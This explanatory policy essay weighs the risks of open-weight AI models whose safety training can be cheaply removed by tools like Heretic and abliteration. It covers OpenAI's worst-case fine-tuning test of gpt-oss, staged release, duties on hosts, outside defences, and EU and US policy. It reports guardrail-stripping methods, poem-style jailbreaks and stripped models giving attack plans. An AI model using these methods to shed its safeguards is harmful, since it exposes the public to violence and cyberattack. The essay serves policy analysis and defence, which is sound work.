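The best argument for an automated tool is that it makes testing easy. A small developer can find out in an afternoon how its model behaves without refusals, and the Financial Times used Heretic to show the public what specialists already knew. But a toolmaker could have given the program to developers, government institutes and reporters without releasing it to everyone. Weidmann defends Heretic on other grounds, including his objection to a few companies deciding what a model may discuss. People who share that objection will see easier access as a benefit,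 so the disagreement is partly about values.

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend considering the family of methods likely to follow from a publication. Judging the finding as if nobody would build on it would be too lenient on researchers, because each contributor can point out that removal was already possible. The fine-tuning researchers could point to the hobbyists, Arditi's team pointed to fine-tuning, and the maker of an automated tool can point to Arditi's team. Each may be right that the latest step was small, but together the steps turned a job for practised hobbyists into one that newspaper reporters finished in under ten minutes.

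Holding researchers responsible for everything that others build would go too far, since almost any discovery about how models work could help someone alter them. It is reasonable to expect researchers to consider, before they publish, how easily others could automate the method and whether defenders could act on the warning. Whoever later packages the method for general use is responsible for that separate decision, usually made with better evidence of demand. By November 2025, anyone could see on Hugging Face that people wanted models without safety training, a demand that Arditi's supervisor says he failed to foresee in 2024.

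## What developers, hosts and governments can rely on

Most people who use an open-weight model never handle its weights. An airline's chatbot may well run on one, but the airline holds the files, so its customers can't remove the safety training any more than they could remove ChatGPT's. Safety training still limits what these customers can get from the model, and it still limits people who could get a copy with the training removed but won't go to the trouble. It is less clear what developers, hosts and governments can rely on against determined users.

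### What safety training still does

An organisation that installs an open-weight model and leaves it unaltered gets a fair amount of protection. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the released version of gpt-oss refused so consistently that it scored zero on one set of questions about making biological threats. OpenAI also trained it to resist jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in a web page or an email for the model to read. The outsider has no access to the organisation's copy of the weights, so they can't remove its safety training.

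Refusal probably also stops some people who ask on impulse. A teenager whose request is refused has to find a stripped model and get it running, and may lose interest before then. Nobody has measured how many people give up. The number has presumably fallen as installation has become easier, and services that offer stripped models through a browser remove most of the remaining trouble.

An organisation that relies on a model to refuse harmful requests should test the exact copy it runs. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the user intends no harm, and a copy from a redistributor may differ from the original in unlabelled ways.

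None of this stops somebody who wants to do harm and has an afternoon to spare.

### Testing a release as if its safeguards were gone

Developers have often supported an open release by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe requests. OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace and Olivia Watkins, who studied gpt-oss, object that this rate describes only the version the developer releases, which an attacker can modify. They therefore tried to measure the most dangerous version an attacker could produce. If that version could do serious harm, a high refusal rate doesn't justify publishing the weights. If it couldn't, the developer can publish them without claiming that the refusals will last.

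The researchers imagined an attacker who could not have built the model from scratch but had technical expertise, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Acting as this attacker, they removed the model's refusals and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the results with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in both fields. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

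The researchers easily cut the refusal rate to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The altered model scored above human experts on the biological questions that the released version had refused, partly because it now answered them and partly because it had become better at biology. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had trained it specifically for this. It beat o3 by one point on one in-house biology test and scored lower than o3 on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

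The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from weak general skills such as managing time and using tools. No version did better than o3. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching public code on a private machine, but they would be hard to hide on somebody else's network.

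According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

The study is more convincing about how gpt-oss compares with other open models than about the most an attacker could achieve. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss adds. But they used fairly little data and simple tools, and they acknowledge that other methods might have made the model more capable. Attackers will also have better methods in a few years, and they will still have access to the gpt-oss weights.

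The main objection to this approach is that it compares each new model only with those already released. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at 100 on some scale, the best open model scores 70, and each new release adds three points. After ten releases the best open model reaches 100, yet each of the ten developers could truthfully say it had added very little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this, and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. A worst-case test therefore needs a fixed limit that no release may exceed, whatever competitors have already published. A similar study of Kimi K3 might have been less reassuring, since K3 can attack weakly defended company networks even with its safety training in place.

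Developers may also have little incentive to run such a test well. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a developer who builds the most powerful attack it can may discover a danger it can't fix, and would then have to admit releasing the model anyway. They want outsiders with better-aligned incentives to lead the testing. OpenAI published its study, but the result was favourable, so this doesn't show that a company would publish an unfavourable one.

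Few major open-weight releases come with a published test of removing the model's safety training. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wrote in July 2026 that he knew of none, but he overlooked gpt-oss. OpenAI had removed that model's refusals and published the result in August 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025, and found tests of deliberate tampering only for gpt-oss. They chose the models in October 2025, so their check doesn't cover releases from 2026, and they caution that a developer may take precautions without reporting them.

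### Holding back the weights

Because nobody can undo an open release, some specialists want developers to release models in stages. A developer can offer a model to a few testers, then to registered customers through an API, and publish the weights only after watching how people use it. Casper and colleagues value this approach because the developer may discover unexpected uses while it can still improve the safeguards or change its plans.

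The most capable models might never reach the last stage. Hadley argues that if a model is highly capable and its guardrails prove removable, the proportionate response may be a controlled release or no release. Meta does not release versions that it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times. If Meta counts refusal training as a sufficient mitigation, this rule offers little protection in an open release, because users can remove the training.

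A trial period before a model's weights are published helps only if a bad result can stop the release. Moonshot began hosting Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights on 27 July. The British and American testing institutes published their findings about the model's weak guardrails on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights as planned. The eleven days gave defenders some warning, but there is no public evidence that anything learned in that time could have changed the decision to release.

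Researchers have also looked for intermediate forms of access. In a split deployment, the developer keeps part of the model on its own servers and gives users the rest, so they can't run the whole model without the developer. This makes the model slower, because the two parts must keep exchanging information, and nobody knows how hard it would be for an attacker to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also tie a model to special secure chips, which few users have, or publish it in encrypted form and control which requests it accepts. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, according to Casper and colleagues. Kimi K2 has a trillion, more than 10,000 times as many. For now, a developer that wants to keep control of a large model will usually have to host it.

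The obvious objection to withholding weights is that somebody else will release a similar model, so one company's restraint only delays the danger. Casper and colleagues put open models six to 12 months behind closed ones, and newer measurements mostly give a shorter gap, so the delay might be brief. A few months could still matter if defenders use them to repair software. A trial period before release also reveals little about people who plan to remove the model's safety training, since they have good reason to wait for the weights.

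It is also hard to decide where to set the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that policymakers have "rather arbitrarily" settled on 10²⁶ operations of training computation as the point at which a model might need special rules. A threshold based on what a model can do makes more sense, but it is only as good as the worst-case tests behind it. In the reports that Casper and colleagues examined, none of the ten developers mentioned staged release.

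### Duties on hubs and hosting companies

The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so most people who want a version without safety training will have to use one hosted by a company. That company receives the requests, takes the payments and can close accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "low-hanging fruit" to require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

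They argue that finding misuse afterwards is much easier than training a model to refuse it. A model has to judge each request with little idea of who is asking or why. An analyst can review hundreds of requests from the same account and, if a disinformation campaign then appears on social media, use it as evidence of the customer's intent. The risk of prosecution may also deter people. Hadley similarly wants hosting companies to make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale.

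Closed models already work this way, and their safeguards also fail. NPR noted in its report for WXXI News that people have got past the guardrails of popular chatbots by phrasing requests as poems. In a July 2026 comparison of four leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attacks, but the testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. A closed model's provider can respond by changing the filters or the model for everyone at once. A company that hosts an open-weight model can do the same for its own customers, but not for people who run their own copies.

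There is little public evidence about how well monitoring works. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor found that developers had disclosed almost nothing about monitoring, apart from Microsoft and OpenAI's account of their efforts against hacking groups. A duty to report misuse would also produce some of the evidence needed to judge whether the duty is worthwhile.

Hubs are in a weaker position because they supply files and don't see how people use them. They can still remove a model or restrict who may download it. Hugging Face's current rules depend on a model's purpose. Similarly, GitHub told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because of its educational value. Banning every stripped model would be simpler than judging purpose, but would also shut out researchers and security testers.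 A hub could instead check the identity of people who download the most capable stripped models.

A hub can apply any such rule only if it knows which models people have altered. Uploaders may lie, and Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as compression can make a model's watermark (a hidden identifying mark) undetectable. Testing whether two models are related takes little work, but tracing the ancestry of every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands of new models a day. A hub is therefore better equipped to investigate a complaint than to search its whole collection.

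The main objection to these duties is that they don't cover people who run a model privately. This matters more for sexual images of real people, where suitable models run on a laptop and the evidence of harm is clearest, than for cyberattacks, where the most capable models are too large for most people to run. Customers can also move to a host in a country with looser rules. Monitoring also reduces other customers' privacy, because a company can't look for criminals without examining what everyone asks. A hospital that chose an open-weight model to keep patients' data private would have to run it on its own machines, which it can already do.

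### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort elsewhere. Kapoor also worked on the framework for marginal risk, and the two arguments are related. The pair's central example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tempts the recipient to open a harmful link or attachment. The message may be a normal note about a deadline. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

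If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even a safeguard that nobody could remove would fail against much misuse, because criminals could ask for things that look innocent. The two conclude that defences belong mainly at the point where an attacker tries to use what the model has produced. Against phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work equally well whether the message was written by a model stripped of its safety training, a closed model or a person.

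Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and a way to grow and spread a pathogen, and most questions about these steps look like ordinary biology. Suppliers can check who is buying dangerous materials without knowing whether the buyer has used AI. In cybersecurity, defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers use them. Once a flaw is repaired, attackers can't exploit it with any model, including future models that have had their safety training removed.

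Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for safety training when content is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They think a model should refuse to produce AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, for example. They first included sexual images made without consent, then corrected themselves, because a model can't determine whether the person shown has agreed. They still think it worthwhile for a developer to block all nude images, at least in a closed model, because users lose far less from that than they would from a block on all emails.

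Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Given the exceptions, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and differ mostly over how often a protection in the model is worth the effort. It is worthwhile less often for open-weight models than for closed ones, because users may remove it.

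A more serious objection, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit, is that outside defences shift the burden from developers to everyone else. People have to make many adjustments, such as changing how they judge whether a picture is real now that any photograph might be artificial. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should morally bear part of this burden, but say the law has no means of making them do so.

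Defences outside the model also need something to intercept. A supplier can check an order and an email service can scan a link, but when a model stripped of its safety training encourages a lonely person to commit violence, there may be no purchase or message to stop. These defences also have to keep up with attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in March 2024, before an open model could carry out a long attack on a simulated company network by itself. Patching is still the right defence against such an attack, but a small hospital may take months to patch a flaw that an attacker can exploit within days.

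The OpenAI team that tested gpt-oss makes a similar recommendation for a different reason. It thinks even small open models could eventually reach the High threshold, so it calls for more investment in protecting society against biological and cyber threats, as well as better safeguards in the models.

### Who keeps the unrestricted models

Restricting open models could also concentrate power. Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever". His prediction is extreme, but this inequality already exists. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a private version of o3 that does not refuse requests, while a small country usually gets only the version with safeguards.

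Casper and colleagues take the dangers of open weights seriously, but they also see risks in keeping weights closed. They write that releasing some models' weights might enable serious misuse, that keeping others closed might hinder open science or concentrate large amounts of power, and that some models might pose major risks either way.

The objection is strongest against withholding weights, because the developer then decides who may use the model and on what terms. It has some force against duties on hosts, because large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. It is very weak against worst-case testing, software patching and checks on dangerous purchases, which don't take models away from anyone.

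Removing refusals also does less to spread power than Weidmann suggests. A small state that wants independence from American companies needs the weights, a licence to use them and enough computers. It can run a public service on a model that still refuses to help with a bombing. For most organisations that value open models, safety training is at worst an occasional nuisance. It is a greater obstacle for some journalists, security testers and academics, who have the best claim to a model without it.

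Greater equality of power can also be dangerous. Hadley fears that a few committed people with a laptop will be able to challenge much larger organisations, including states. Someone can consistently want small groups to have more power against governments without wanting every small group to have a model that will help plan an attack.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who openly publish general-purpose models from some of its duties, chiefly those on documentation. To qualify, developers must let people use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights and information about its design and use, says the law firm Slaughter and May. They also can't charge for the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The exemption therefore favours developers who let others alter their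 models.

The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models with "systemic risk", its category for models with the most serious possible effects. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of such models must notify the Commission while developing them and take steps to ensure their safety and security, even if they publish the weights.

Someone who removes a model's safety training will rarely count as a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, a person who modifies a model may take on a provider's duties, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original training cost $30 million, a third of that computation would cost $10 million, whereas Arditi and colleagues estimated that abliterating a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5. By that measure,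 the duties stay with the original developer, who has no control over the altered copy. Other laws may still apply to the person who made or used it.

Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a chapter on safety and security. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code's examples of safety measures include training a model to refuse harmful requests and phasing in access, starting with an API for registered users. Both measures can remain effective for as long as the provider runs a closed model, but on an open model they are much less effective once somebody alters the weights.

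The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only a year later. These powers include requesting information, demanding access to a model and ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could make a developer take down its page and stop supporting the model, but it could not retrieve the copies people already have. The Commission can achieve most with open-weight models by acting before release, when the developer has notified it and still has the only copy.

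### American policy

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights and prepare to act if the evidence changed, but not restrict them immediately. Casper and colleagues cite the agency's report among several works on the benefits of open weights, such as wider research and less concentrated power. The open models of that time were far less capable than K3, so the recommendation is not a judgement on current models.

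Many members of Congress first saw a model stripped of its safety training on 22 April 2026, when NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, gave House members a closed-door demonstration. According to a Politico article, which the House Homeland Security Committee republished as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), the lawmakers typed in their own questions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. NCITE also presented research in which an ordinary model refused to plan an attack on the country's 250th anniversary celebrations, while an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

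The researchers returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations (NCITE, 2026). One model explained how to carry out an attack, and when a congressional staffer asked whether to go ahead, it answered yes. Representative Don Bacon, whose Nebraska district includes NCITE's headquarters, had not known such models existed.

These demonstrations are good evidence that stripped models are easy to obtain and will answer almost anything. It is hard to judge from them how much risk these models add, because the published accounts do not cover whether the plans would have worked or how much of them a search engine would have supplied. Politico also reported that the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT, a closed model, and that Florida was investigating OpenAI, the company it could question about the model.

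A week after the first demonstration, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, opened an investigation into the growing use of Chinese models, including open-weight ones. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. Congress can discourage Americans from using these companies' models but has much less influence over whether the companies publish the weights.

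The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). President Trump gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. This could give defenders an advantage over attackers. It also gives officials a say in who gets a powerful model first, the kind of arrangement that worries people like Weidmann.

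The order does not mention open weights. It covers cyber abilities but not biology or terrorism, and it expressly does not authorise the government to require a licence or prior approval for publishing a model. A developer that declines to take part can therefore publish its weights without showing the government any test results, even if the model's safeguards are easy to remove.

Much of the rest of the order concerns defences outside the model. It sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute patches. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. It directs prosecutors to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers, whatever kind of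 model they use.
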